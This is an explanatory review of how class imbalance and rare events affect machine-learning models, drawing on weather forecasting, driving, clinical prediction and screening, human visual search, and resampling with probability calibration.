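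In *Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model*, Fang, He and colleagues (2021) studied how imbalance changes this arrangement. In their simplified model, the earlier layers can produce any features, but the average size of the features and the average size of the class vectors are each limited. These limits stand in for weight decay, a common training penalty that keeps a network's weights small. Majority classes account for most of the average loss, so the best solution within these limits mainly separates those classes from one another. As the imbalance ratio rises, the angles between the minority vectors shrink. Above a critical ratio, the minority vectors coincide, and the network gives all minority classes the same probability as one another for any given input. Fang and colleagues call this minority collapse.

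The vectors for the minority classes have been proved to converge as the ratio of majority to minority images per class tends to infinity. Numerical solutions and experiments with real networks suggest that they merge at a finite ratio. In one network with seven majority classes and three minority ones, they merged at a ratio of 5,000 on CIFAR10, a set of small photographs, and at 3,000 on FashionMNIST, a set of clothing images. But each majority class had 5,000 images in CIFAR10 and 6,000 in FashionMNIST, so each minority class had only one or two images respectively, and any network would struggle to learn from so few.

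A second experiment tested the effect of the ratio separately from that of the count. Each minority class had five or six images throughout, and each majority class had either the same number or a thousand times as many. Accuracy on the minority classes fell at the higher ratio, even though they had just as many training images. In one FashionMNIST run it was 5.5%, worse than the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes. Some of this fall may have a simpler cause than merged vectors, because a network trained mostly on majority images should favour majority classes when it is unsure. Fang and colleagues report that many of the errors did favour majority classes.

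Stronger weight decay makes the minority-class vectors merge at a lower imbalance ratio. Weaker decay raises that ratio but does not rule out the collapse, because the imbalance can be arbitrarily large. A dataset with one hazard class and one safe class is unaffected, since it does not have two minority vectors to merge. The collapse matters more for a car that has to distinguish a deer from a mattress on the road. The car might still detect something unusual, but it could not use the class to predict whether the object will move.

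### Learning from a single example

Some kinds of event appear only once in a dataset. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argues that a model has to memorise such cases to achieve close to the best possible accuracy. Memorisation has a precise meaning here:

memorisation of an example = P(correct on it, if trained with it) − P(correct on it, if trained without it)

A value near 1 means that the model gets the example right only because the example was in the training data.

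The argument assumes that each class is a mixture of subgroups, a few common and many rare. Photographs of birds, for instance, cover many species, angles and backgrounds. A dataset of n examples will contain some subgroups exactly once. One of these single examples may come from a subgroup that makes up about 1/n of all cases, in which case learning its label will help with similar cases in future. Or it may come from a subgroup so rare that it will probably never appear again. A learner cannot distinguish these two kinds from a single example, so it has to memorise both to get the benefit of the first.

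Feldman puts a price on failing to do so:

expected error ≥ best possible error + τ × (expected number of single examples the model gets wrong)

Here τ is the average frequency of a subgroup, given that it appeared exactly once in the data. Feldman considers a case with 50,000 examples and 50,000 subgroups, in which the second most common subgroup is half as frequent as the first, the third is a third as frequent, and so on. About 17% of the examples are then the only ones from their subgroup, and τ is about 0.47/50,000. A model that guesses their labels from ten equally common classes gets 90% of them wrong, which adds 0.17 × 0.9 × 0.47, or about 7 percentage points, to its error. The best possible error in this case is about 15%.

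The result depends on a single example's label being hard to predict from the other data. If a model can infer from other vehicles that an unfamiliar kind of lorry is dangerous to hit, it doesn't have to memorise that lorry. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, cautions that theoretical settings of this kind may not carry over to typical datasets. But Feldman points to some supporting evidence from privacy-preserving training, which prevents memorisation by limiting the influence of any single example. In one set of results, this training lowered accuracy from 99.2% to 98% on handwritten digits and from 92.8% to 82.7% on photographs of house numbers. It also adds random noise, which may explain part of the drop.

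The argument is also limited for safety because it concerns average error. If a subgroup is much rarer than 1/n, a dataset of n examples will probably contain none of it, so the model has nothing to memorise. If an example does appear, memorising it hardly changes the average error but could still prevent a great deal of harm. A subgroup that is a hundred times rarer than another but a thousand times as harmful matters ten times as much. Memorisation can also do harm when labels are wrong, since a network that memorises a crash mislabelled as safe may repeat the mistake in similar situations.

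Memorising examples may also help a model handle combinations missing from its training data. Zhou, Ma and Ge (2025) proved in *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* that a simple linear model can learn the effects of features seen only once and then predict correctly when several of them occur together. They also trained neural networks to add up three handwritten digits, with 9 the rarest digit. Networks that processed each digit separately handled unseen combinations well, while one that processed all three images together did much worse. In another test, they added symbols that each appeared only once in training. Networks that processed images separately could handle two such symbols together if they had memorised them, but strong weight decay prevented this.

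This is encouraging for rare scenarios, but addition is an unusually easy way to combine things because each digit contributes the same amount regardless of the others. Late braking, by contrast, may be harmless on a dry road but disastrous on ice. A model that learned the effects of ice and late braking separately and then added them could badly underestimate the danger.

### Ratio, count, overlap and clusters

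Class overlap and small clusters within the rare class add to the effects of the class ratio and the number of rare examples, and the four usually occur together. According to *A Theoretical and Empirical Taxonomy of Imbalance in Binary Classification*, no general theory yet connects the class ratio and the geometry of the data to a classifier's expected error, but some of the effects can still be told apart.

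The ratio matters much more when the classes overlap. The formula for precision, written as odds and applied to any piece of evidence, is

odds of a hazard = (hazards / safe windows) × (how typical the evidence is of hazards / how typical it is of safe driving)

If a dataset has a million safe windows for each hazardous one, the odds of a hazard start at one to a million. A sensor pattern that is a thousand times more likely in a hazardous window than in a safe one raises those odds to only one to a thousand. A pattern that is a billion times more likely raises them to a thousand to one in favour of a hazard. When the evidence is that clear, even a very high ratio of safe to hazardous windows does little harm to the final prediction, although the model may still need many batches to learn the pattern.

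Mustapha, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Impact of Class Imbalance on the Learning Dynamics*, found signs of this in neural networks trained on 30 datasets. They measured class separation with a silhouette coefficient, which is near 1 for well-separated groups and near 0 for overlapping ones. In a network-intrusion dataset with an imbalance ratio of 110 and a coefficient of 0.91, the network learned both classes equally fast and did well on both in testing. On most of the other datasets, it learned the majority class first. It eventually fitted the minority training examples too, but did worse on new minority examples.

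The number of examples also mattered. A mammography dataset and a dataset about proteins in the bacterium *E. coli* had nearly the same coefficient, at 0.45 and 0.46. The mammography data had the higher ratio, 42 against 36, but only the *E. coli* network initially ignored the minority class. Mustapha and colleagues attribute this to the small size of the *E. coli* dataset, which had 281 examples, only seven of them in the minority class. The two datasets differ in many other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than Fang and colleagues' experiment, which changed the ratio while holding the minority count fixed.

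Adding safe windows to a dataset with 100 hazards makes it more unbalanced but removes no information about the hazards. The hazards then count for less in the average loss, and a smaller share of training batches contains one. Changes to the training procedure can in principle make up for both effects. A dataset with only seven hazards is missing information about them, which better training cannot supply, though knowledge from other data might.

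When rare events form separate clusters, fewer examples are useful for predicting any one kind of event than the total count. Researchers sometimes sort minority examples into four types: safe ones surrounded by their own class, borderline ones near the other class, rare ones in small isolated groups, and outliers on their own. Suppose a dataset contains 100 hazards, and one type, such as a load falling from a lorry, normally accounts for 1% of hazards. The chance that the dataset has no example of a falling load is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%, and the chance that it has more than two is only 8%. The number of events useful for predicting falling loads is then closer to one than to 100. Giving every hazard a thousand times more weight would reduce the imbalance between hazards and safe windows, but falling loads would still make up the same small share of the hazards.

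## How do models perform on events that were rare in their training data?

Rare events are often hard for reasons other than rarity, so a model's poor score on them does not prove that more examples would have helped. A more convincing test is to remove one kind of event from the training data, retrain the model and compare it with one trained on all the data. The best experiments of this kind come from weather forecasting, where AI models learn from decades of global records and now compete with weather services' physics-based models.

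### Removing the strongest storms

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, removed the strongest tropical cyclones from the training data of FourCastNet, an AI weather model. The data were global snapshots for 1979 to 2015 from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather. Stronger cyclones have lower air pressure at the centre, so the team dropped every snapshot in which the pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals. This removed a quarter of the snapshots and, roughly speaking, every storm in Categories 3 to 5, the three strongest on the usual scale.

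They prepared four other training sets for comparison and trained five models on each of the five sets. They tested how well the models forecast 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023, whose pressure in ERA5 fell below 970 hectopascals.

| Training data | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
|---|---|
| Everything | Storms intensify, but not quite enough |
| A random quarter removed, strong storms kept | About the same |
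| Strong storms removed everywhere | Pressure barely falls below 980; storms that are already strong weaken |
| Strong storms removed from the Western Pacific only | Western Pacific storms intensify, many to well below 970 |
| Strong storms removed from the North Atlantic only | North Atlantic storms intensify, many to well below 970 |

In 2023, Hurricane Lee's winds rose by 140 km/h in a single day. Nearly all the forecasts from models trained on strong storms reached Category 5 pressure, although about a day late. Every forecast from the models trained without strong storms began with Lee weakening and kept its pressure above 980 hectopascals for all five days. Anyone relying on those forecasts would have prepared for a Category 3 storm.

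The second row of the table rules out the smaller amount of training data as the cause of the failure. The models trained without strong storms did about as well as the others on global weather, weaker cyclones and even the paths of the Category 5 storms, so a developer who checked only those measures would have missed the problem.

The training data still contained plenty of storms outside the tropics with pressure below 988 hectopascals. Training on these storms did not help the models with tropical ones, because pressure and wind are related differently there. In the tropics, winds get much stronger as pressure falls, while elsewhere very low pressure can come with light winds.

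Training on strong tropical storms from another ocean helped. On 3 of the 13 Western Pacific storms, the models trained without any strong storms from that region performed about as well as those trained on all the data. They forecast most of the others less well, possibly because their training set had too few strong storms overall. The Western Pacific accounted for about half of the strong storms in the data and the North Atlantic for only about 9%.

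The experiment compares training on no strong storms with training on many, since a quarter of the original snapshots contained one somewhere in the tropics. It therefore does not show how many a model needs, or how performance declines as they become scarcer. It also covers only one model, because training each version took about a week on four graphics processors. Sun and colleagues expected other AI weather models to fail in the same way, since they learn by the same basic process.

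### Rain that had already fallen elsewhere

Some of the same researchers used an April 2024 storm in Dubai as a second test. About 60 mm of rain fell in 12 hours, averaged over a square 100 km across. The maximum in the training data for that area was 33 mm, yet two AI models, GraphCast and AIFS, forecast more than 50 mm five days ahead. In *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026) asked whether the models had extrapolated from weaker rain in Dubai or learned from heavier rain in similar storms elsewhere.

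Researchers trained GraphCast further on data that capped rainfall in similar storms outside the Dubai area at 30 mm per 12 hours but left Dubai's own records unchanged. If the model had been extrapolating from local rain, its forecast for Dubai should not have changed, but it fell to slightly above 30 mm. The model still predicted the right pattern of winds and pressure over Arabia, and its accuracy on global weather hardly changed.

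This is good evidence that the forecast depended on storms elsewhere, but it is weaker than the cyclone experiment in one respect. Capping the rainfall hid the heavy storms, but it also gave the model false examples, in which conditions that should have brought 60 or 100 mm brought only 30. Some of the drop may come from those examples. Removing the storms and training from scratch would show whether it did, but the team considered this too expensive.

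Models also sometimes failed when their training data included similar events. GraphCast's training data included a storm outside the tropics that brought 126 mm of rain in 12 hours, but its five-day forecasts for five later storms with 90 to 100 mm peaked at only 30 to 60 mm. Sun and colleagues attribute part of this to smoothing. If a model places a small patch of heavy rain slightly wrong, the loss penalises it twice, once for the rain it missed and once for the rain that did not fall. Forecasting lighter rain over a wider area reduces the risk of this double penalty, and would still do so if the training data had more examples of heavy rain.

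With some help, one generative model has gone beyond the storms it was trained on. In *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records*, Tsao, Chaney and colleagues (2026) built StormGen, which takes the start of a storm over southeast Texas and generates hour-by-hour rainfall for the rest. They withheld the 96 most extreme stretches of storm from training, including Hurricane Harvey, and generated 32 versions of each. For a typical withheld storm, about a third of the versions came within a factor of 1.25 of both its true duration and its peak intensity. But the researchers had set StormGen to produce an extreme storm, whereas a warning system must predict one from the weather alone, as FourCastNet had to.

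### Record-breaking weather

Field evidence covers many more events than these experiments, but its interpretation is disputed. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, April 2026) compared three AI models with HRES, the leading European physics-based forecast. The study divided the world's land into grid cells and counted a record whenever a value in 2020 went beyond anything in that cell and calendar month from 1979 to 2017. This gave 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, many of them from neighbouring cells in the same event.

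Most of the AI models outperformed HRES, a physics-based weather model, across all weather, but HRES had smaller errors on record-breaking events at nearly every lead time (the time between the forecast and the event). The AI models predicted too few records, and their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which an event broke the previous record. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the AI models have a structural problem with extrapolation.

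Two groups replied in October 2026 that even a perfect model would seem to underpredict if it were graded only on days when records were broken. The AI models in the comparison each give a single forecast and are trained to minimise squared error, so their best forecast is the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose tomorrow's high is equally likely to be 36, 38 or 40°C and the record is 39°C. The best single forecast is 38°C. If the record is broken, the high is 40°C and the forecast is 2°C too low, even though nobody could have made a better one with the same information.

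That argument explains the underprediction but not HRES's lead. HRES is a single physical simulation, so in this example it might forecast 36, 38 or 40°C. Its forecasts on the record days would also average 38°C, and its squared error would be larger than that of the steady 38°C forecast. HRES must have had better information or some other advantage to be more accurate on those days.

HRES's advantage on temperature records seems to depend partly on the data used to score the forecasts. Zhang and colleagues mainly scored the AI models against ERA5, on which they were trained, and HRES against its own starting conditions. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison on a coarser grid, scoring every model against the same reference. For heat and cold records two days ahead, all three AI models beat HRES with ERA5 as the reference, but HRES beat them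 when the reference was HRES's own data. Zhang and colleagues had also scored versions of two AI models adapted to HRES's data against that data, and HRES won there too. For the strength of record winds, HRES had smaller errors with either reference.

Even single AI forecasts may contain more information about extremes than their raw values show. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) applied the same statistical correction to every model's forecasts before scoring them. After this correction, GraphCast and another AI model, FuXi, gave the most informative forecasts of extremes in most settings, including at record-breaking thresholds.

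Newer AI weather models avoid much of the problem by producing an ensemble, a set of several dozen possible forecasts whose spread gives probabilities. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat extremes* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) tested two such models, WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen, against the European physics-based ensemble on heat over land in 2022. Of the records that occurred, 39–45% were hotter than every forecast in the physics-based ensemble, depending on lead time. The range was 9–17% for WeatherNext 2 and 11–21% for WeatherGen.

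A simple statistical correction reduced the physics-based ensemble's miss rate to 9–16%, so a low miss rate does not require an AI model. The AI models still had better Brier scores than the corrected ensemble. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 for a record, 0 for none). Three days ahead, the Brier score for records was better than the uncorrected ensemble's by 24% for WeatherNext 2, 21% for WeatherGen and 14% for the corrected ensemble.

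The miss rates were much higher against readings from 5,778 weather stations. About half of the station records were above every AI forecast, and 62–63% were above every physics-based one. Some of these misses occur because a station measures one spot, while the forecast covers a square tens of kilometres across. But people live at particular spots, so the higher miss rates may be closer to what a local warning service would face.

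The choice of reference dataset also affects which events count as records. ERA5 contains 622,799 heat records for 2022 and the HRES data contain 795,818, but only 317,268 appear in both. Measured against ERA5, the two AI models' advantage on records was much smaller and sometimes disappeared.

Van Velthoven and colleagues tested whether AI ensembles keep their advantage over a physics-based ensemble well beyond the previous record. They measured distance beyond the record in standard deviations of each location's yearly extremes, and scored four AI ensembles on the part of the forecast beyond each threshold. For heat two days ahead, the AI ensembles improved on the physics-based ensemble by 18–34% at the record and by 55–62% at two standard deviations beyond it.

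About 99% of WeatherNext 2's improvement at the record threshold came from cases in which no record was broken, where it gave records a lower probability than the physics-based ensemble did. Only 28 heat cases went two standard deviations past the record, and on those its forecasts were 18% worse than the ensemble's. WeatherNext 2 raised far fewer false alarms for such extreme heat. The ensemble predicted it about eight times as often as it happened, while WeatherNext 2 predicted it about two-thirds as often as it happened.

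On the 203 cases two standard deviations past a cold record, however, WeatherNext 2's error beyond the threshold was about half that of the physics-based ensemble. The heat and cold cases all come from a single year, and neighbouring cells may share a heatwave or cold spell, so there are fewer independent events than cases.

Cyclones are a harder test than temperature because they cover only about 0.5% of the global grid. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard et al., 2026) tested several AI ensembles on 178 cyclones. FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, predicted the location better than the physics-based ensemble for about 90% of the 41 storms from 2025 that could be scored. But it underestimated the strongest winds, while the physics-based ensemble stayed within 10% of the reference on average. In the FourCastNet experiment, the model also predicted paths well but intensity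 poorly. A cyclone's path depends mostly on large-scale winds that occur all the time, so a model can learn to predict it without seeing many strong cyclones.

The weakness in forecasting cyclone intensity may not be permanent. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* describes WeatherNext Cyclones, whose developers added a worldwide database of historical cyclones to the usual training data. For storms from 2023 to 2025, its forecasts of path, intensity and size were on average as accurate as forecasts that leading operational models made at least a day later. This fits the idea that better data on rare events helped, but the model also differs from its predecessors in other ways.

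These newer results are consistent with the cyclone-removal experiment. A temperature that breaks the record in London may be ordinary in Madrid, and a global model is trained on data from both cities. The experiment removed similar storms from the training data for every region, which makes it a more demanding test than a local record.

### Rare scenarios on the road

No comparable experiment in driving has removed a hazard from the training data of a commercial system. The nearest substitute is a test made only of rare situations, such as WOD-E2E, a dataset Waymo selected from its driving logs. According to Xu and colleagues, it contains 4,021 short segments, about 12 hours of driving in total. They score a model by comparing its planned path with paths that human raters have judged, because a difficult situation may have several acceptable solutions.

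The strongest early result came from Poutine, a vision-language model (Rowe et al., 2025). It won Waymo's 2025 challenge with a score of 7.99 out of 10 on the test set. An earlier version scored 8.12 on the validation set, almost the same score as the expert driver's recorded path.

Scores like these do not measure the effect of rarity, because the scenarios are not rare in the models' training data. *HERMES* (2026), which describes a driving model with added notes on risk, reports that the official split assigns 2,037 of the segments to training, 479 to validation and 1,505 to testing. A model can therefore train on about six hours of nothing but unusual driving before it is tested. To measure the effect of rarity, researchers would have to train one copy of a model with those segments and another with the same amount of ordinary driving. The test also evaluates only the planned path, so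 it does not show what would happen after a slightly wrong turn, when the car would be somewhere the recording does not cover.

*Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (*Fortune*, 2026) reported that several of Waymo's driverless cars entered a construction closure in November 2026, and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. California then barred the company's driverless cars from freeways. Waymo said there were no collisions or injuries, and it then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year.

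The reported facts do not establish that gaps in training data caused these failures. A shortage of examples is a plausible cause, since police cars rarely block freeways, but an outdated map, a failure to recognise the closure or a badly designed rule for passing stopped vehicles could produce the same behaviour. Evidence for the data explanation would include a low count of similar closures in the training set and a test showing that adding more of them fixes the problem.

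### Sepsis and breast cancer

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. *Rare Event Early Detection* (Jin, Stewart et al., 2026) introduces a public dataset for predicting sepsis in badly injured patients. Each example contains one night of seven vital signs, such as heart rate and temperature, used to predict whether sepsis will begin in the next 24 hours. Sepsis began within that time after 440 of the 8,759 nights, an imbalance ratio of 19 to 1.

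That is mild compared with driving, but none of the models did well. The AUC here is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen sepsis night above a randomly chosen ordinary night, so guessing would give 0.50.

| Model | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost (decision trees) | 15% | 15% | 5% | 0.53 |
| Neural network, trained on injured patients only | 28% | 24% | 7% | 0.55 |
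| Neural network, pretrained on general intensive-care patients | 62% | 46% | 8% | 0.60 |

XGBoost raised an alarm on 15% of sepsis nights and on 15% of ordinary nights, which is no better than chance. The best of the three models was a network pretrained to reconstruct the vital signs of a larger group of patients. Its recall was more than twice that of the network without pretraining, but its false-positive rate was also nearly twice as high, so much of the apparent gain came from raising more alarms overall. The rise in AUC from 0.55 to 0.60 is a better measure of the improvement. The pretrained network still raised about 12 false alarms for each case it caught.

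Rarity is probably not the main difficulty. Serious injury causes inflammation and organ problems that look like early sepsis, and seven vital signs may not be enough to tell them apart. All three models were also trained on data in which Jin and colleagues had copied sepsis nights until the classes were equal in size, so the original ratio no longer affected the loss. The remaining difficulties were the small number of distinct sepsis cases and the overlap between the classes, and the results don't show how much each contributed.

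Networks trained on a larger dataset of general intensive-care patients, with a standard definition of sepsis, did no better than chance on the injured patients (AUC 0.50). Both the patients and the definition differed, so either could explain the result. A developer who compared the datasets only by their number of sepsis cases would have expected the larger one to produce better predictions.

AI can help radiologists detect a rare target such as breast cancer, which screening typically finds in 1% of women or fewer. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening…* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to screening with or without AI. Radiologists using AI detected 80.5% of cancers, while pairs of radiologists working without it detected 73.8%. AI-supported screening produced no more false alarms.

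Screening mainly aims to find cancers before they cause symptoms, and the evidence that AI helps with this is less certain. Cancers found between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group, but the difference was not statistically significant. The trial tested AI together with radiologists, so it does not show how the software would perform alone.

These figures also do not show that a model can learn well from very few cancers, because the trial compared ways of reading mammograms and did not vary the software's training data. Cancer is rare among women who attend screening, but hospitals keep their images, so a developer can collect thousands of confirmed cancers and choose how many healthy images to pair with them.

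### When nobody has labelled the failures

Developers want to detect when a language model gives a false answer, including on questions too hard for people to check. One approach, called unsupervised elicitation, looks for signs of truth inside the model without human labels. If most of the model's answers are correct, the unlabelled training set will be unbalanced, and the developer will not know by how much.

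Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, varied the share of correct solutions in a training set of solutions to school mathematics problems from 0% to 100%. They then measured how well each method ranked correct solutions above incorrect ones. They used Llama 3.1 8B, a small open language model.

For two of the methods, the researchers show the model each solution twice, once followed by a statement that it is correct and once by a statement that it is not, and record the model's internal activity each time. They subtract the average activity for each kind of statement to remove the effect of the wording, then look for a pattern that still separates the two versions.

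Subtracting the averages can fail when the dataset is unbalanced. If every solution is correct, every "correct" statement is true and every "not correct" statement is false, so the subtraction removes the difference between true and false along with the difference in wording. As expected, both methods did significantly worse when all the training solutions were correct than when half were.

By the same reasoning, the two methods should also fail when every solution is incorrect, but they did as well in that case as with balanced data, or better. Canavan and colleagues call this surprising. So the explanation is incomplete, and the direction of the imbalance mattered as well as its size. A safety team is more likely to face the unfavourable direction, since it would usually be looking for a few bad answers among many good ones.

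The composition of the unbalanced set did not affect methods that did not learn from it, such as asking the model whether a solution is correct. A developer could also use such a method to guess the labels and then rebalance the data, as Canavan and colleagues suggest, although the guesses might be wrong in ways that matter. The experiment used hidden labels to measure the drop in performance. Developers would not have these labels in real use, so a method could fail without anyone noticing.

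### Human back-up

People, like models, miss more of what they seldom see, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. This makes it less reliable to have a person watch for what the model misses, a common answer to all these weaknesses. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked volunteers to look for tools among other objects in cluttered images, much as airport staff look for weapons in luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

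Human experts also miss more targets when targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. The radiologists missed 30% of those cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half showed cancer, they missed 12%.

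Suppose a model misses 20% of cancers and a radiologist checks every image independently. If the radiologist misses 12% of cancers, 2.4% go undetected by both. If the radiologist misses 30%, 6% do. The true figure is likely to be higher, because faint tumours are hard for both the software and the radiologist to detect, so they tend to miss cancers in the same patients.

Practice can reduce people's tendency to miss rare targets. In *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks*, Wolfe and colleagues (2007) gave volunteers short bursts of training with common targets and immediate feedback. This made them more willing to report a target when they returned to searching for rare ones. Hospitals can offer similar practice with old cases, and airports with fake weapons. But people supervising driverless cars can practise this way only for hazards that somebody has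 already thought of.

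## Does resampling the training data help?

Practice with common targets made Wolfe's volunteers more willing to report rare ones, and resampling has a similar effect on a model. Developers usually resample until the classes are equally common, and a model trained on the balanced data raises many more alarms. Lowering the decision threshold also produces more alarms, so resampling is worthwhile only if it makes the model better at telling hazards from safe situations.

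### Dropping, copying and interpolating

Random undersampling drops majority examples at random. Balancing the million driving windows in the earlier example this way would leave 100 hazards and 100 safe windows, and discard 999,800 safe ones. Random oversampling keeps every example and copies minority examples until the classes are the same size, so each hazard would appear about 9,999 times.

SMOTE, short for Synthetic Minority Over-sampling Technique, creates new minority examples instead of exact copies. Chawla, Bowyer and colleagues published it in 2002. Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues (2026), in *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic*, count more than 34,000 works that cite it, half of them outside computer science. The method treats each example as a list of numbers. It takes a minority example xᵢ, finds its five nearest neighbours within the minority class, picks one of them, xⱼ, at random,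 and places a new example somewhere on the straight line between the two:

x_new = xᵢ + λ(xⱼ − xᵢ), with λ drawn at random between 0 and 1

Suppose that in one hazard the car is closing on the vehicle in front at 10 metres per second with a gap of 20 metres, and in a neighbouring hazard it is closing at 14 metres per second with a gap of 12 metres. If λ is 0.25, the new example has a closing speed of 10 + 0.25 × (14 − 10) = 11 metres per second and a gap of 20 + 0.25 × (12 − 20) = 18 metres.

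SMOTE creates a new example by interpolating between two recorded hazards and labels it a hazard, although nobody has checked that it would be dangerous. The label may be right, but the midpoint between a slow skid on ice and a fast skid on a dry road is a moderate speed on a damp road, which may be safe. Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026), in *Tipping the Balance*, warn that interpolating between patients can produce combinations of laboratory values that no real patient could have. Intharah and colleagues also describe work by one group in which synthetic minority points were often closer to real majority examples than to real minority ones.

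Interpolation also cannot supply a kind of hazard that is missing from the data. If no lorry drops its load in the recordings, for example, none will in the synthetic examples. With 100 hazards and five neighbours each, there are at most 500 connecting lines, and all 999,800 synthetic hazards would lie on them.

SMOTE also creates a privacy problem because it places synthetic records on straight lines between real ones. Real records rarely fall in a perfectly straight line, so when three records do, the middle one is almost certainly synthetic. A point where at least three such lines meet is a real record. According to Intharah and colleagues, an attack using these patterns recovered 85% of the real minority records on average, with no false matches. A hospital that published SMOTE data about patients with a rare disease could expose those patients.

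### A deliberate change of base rate

By the odds formula given earlier, the odds of a hazard are the prior odds (the number of hazards per safe window) times the strength of the evidence. Random undersampling and oversampling change the first factor. They leave the second alone, because a random sample of safe windows looks like safe windows in general. A model that learns perfectly from resampled data therefore gives

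model's odds = training prior odds × strength of evidence

while the correct odds in actual use are

true odds = true prior odds × strength of evidence

Dividing the second equation by the first removes the evidence and leaves a correction:

true odds = model's odds × (true prior odds / training prior odds)

Suppose a model trained on equal numbers of hazardous and safe windows gives a new window a score of 0.9, in a setting where the base rate of hazards is 0.1%. A score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1. The prior odds were 1 in training, but the true prior odds are 0.001/0.999, or 1/999, so the corrected odds are 9/999, a probability of about 0.9%. Reading the score as the probability of a hazard would therefore overestimate the danger about a hundredfold.

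*Understanding random resampling techniques for class imbalance* (2024) proposes a formula to correct models trained on artificially balanced data and reports that uncorrected models were very poorly calibrated. The formula needs the true base rate, which is easy to supply when a developer has just resampled a representative dataset, but harder when the base rate in deployment is unknown or changing.

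Measured errors are close to the size this reasoning implies. In *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022) simulated patients with outcomes at rates of 30%, 10% and 1%, balanced the training data and fitted logistic regressions. They measured the calibration intercept, which is the amount to add to the logarithm of the predicted odds to make the predictions right on average. For a balanced training set, the formula gives an intercept equal to the natural logarithm of the true prior odds, which is −4.6 at a base rate of 1% and −2.2 at 10%. The simulations produced median intercepts of −4.5 or lower at 1% and −2.1 or lower at 10%.

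Giving one class more weight in the loss shifts the probabilities in the same way. The review *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide* (2025) describes a suicide prediction model whose developers gave each death 124 times the weight of each person who did not die by suicide. By the odds formula, such a model would give a 50% risk for someone whose true risk was 1 in 125.

### Moving the threshold instead

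If the probabilities are right, the best threshold is the earlier 1/(M + 1), where M is the harm from a missed event (C_FN, for false negative) divided by the harm from a false alarm (C_FP, for false positive). Written with the two harms, the rule is to raise an alarm when the probability p satisfies

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

A doctor who treats every patient with a risk above 10%, for instance, accepts up to nine unnecessary treatments for each necessary one.

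Developers who balance the training data and keep the usual 50% threshold are also making a judgement about harm, though few intend to. By the correction formula, a score of 0.5 from a balanced model corresponds to a true probability equal to the base rate, so the system raises an alarm whenever a case is riskier than average. That is the best policy only if M equals the imbalance ratio, and the rarity of hazards gives no indication of how harmful it is to miss one. For the million driving windows, this policy means treating a missed hazard as 9,999 times as harmful as needless braking. If the developers think the right figure is 1,000, they should raise the threshold on the balanced model's score from 0.5 to about 0.91.

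Van den Goorbergh and colleagues compared balancing the training data with lowering the decision threshold, using data from 3,369 women with tumours in or near the ovaries, 20% of which were malignant. With a 50% threshold, a logistic regression trained on the original data detected 31% of the malignant tumours in the test set and cleared 96% of the benign ones. Lowering the threshold to 19.2%, the share of malignant tumours in the training data, gave much the same results as balancing the data and keeping the threshold at 50%. Either way, the models detected 69% to 75% of malignant tumours and cleared 74% to 78% of benign ones. The AUC was 0.79 to 0.80 throughout, so balancing the data did not improve the ranking of cases.

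At treatment thresholds of 30% or more, a doctor who relied on a balanced model's inflated probabilities would have done worse than one who treated nobody. This comparison weighs unnecessary treatments against necessary ones at the rate that the threshold implies.

### Wider tests

Carriero, Luijken and colleagues (2024), in *The harms of class imbalance corrections for machine learning based prediction models*, tested six algorithms, including some more flexible than logistic regression, on simulated patients with event rates of 50%, 20% and 2%. They generated 2,000 datasets for each of 18 combinations of event rate, sample size and number of measurements. In every combination, models trained without correction for class imbalance had equal or better calibration on average, and the corrected models generally overestimated risk.

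Andersen and colleagues tested resampling on data from real patients, which are messier than simulated data. They assembled ten clinical datasets covering 605,842 patients, with event rates from 1.9% to 34.9%, and invited the developers of several published models to retrain them with only the class proportions changed. Undersampling made no significant difference to the AUC, while oversampling lowered it by only 0.002 and SMOTE by only 0.01. The Brier score, where lower is better, rose by between 0.029 and 0.080.

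Those increases are large for rare events. In one dataset, 4% of participants had undiagnosed diabetes, so predicting a 4% risk for everyone would give a Brier score of about 0.038. A boosted-tree model scored 0.027 when trained on the original data and 0.184 when trained after undersampling. The second score is nearly five times worse than that of the uniform prediction, even though the model's AUC was still 0.83.

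Undersampling did improve the AUC in one case, from 0.88 to 0.91, for a random forest that predicted dangerously low blood sugar in intensive care. Its dataset was the largest and had the rarest event. Andersen and colleagues suggest that dropping most of the 3.7 million measurements may have kept the majority class from dominating how the trees split the data. But the area under the precision-recall curve, which depends more on the cases with the highest scores, fell from 0.22 to 0.19. A hospital that could respond only to the most urgent alarms might well be worse off with the resampled model.

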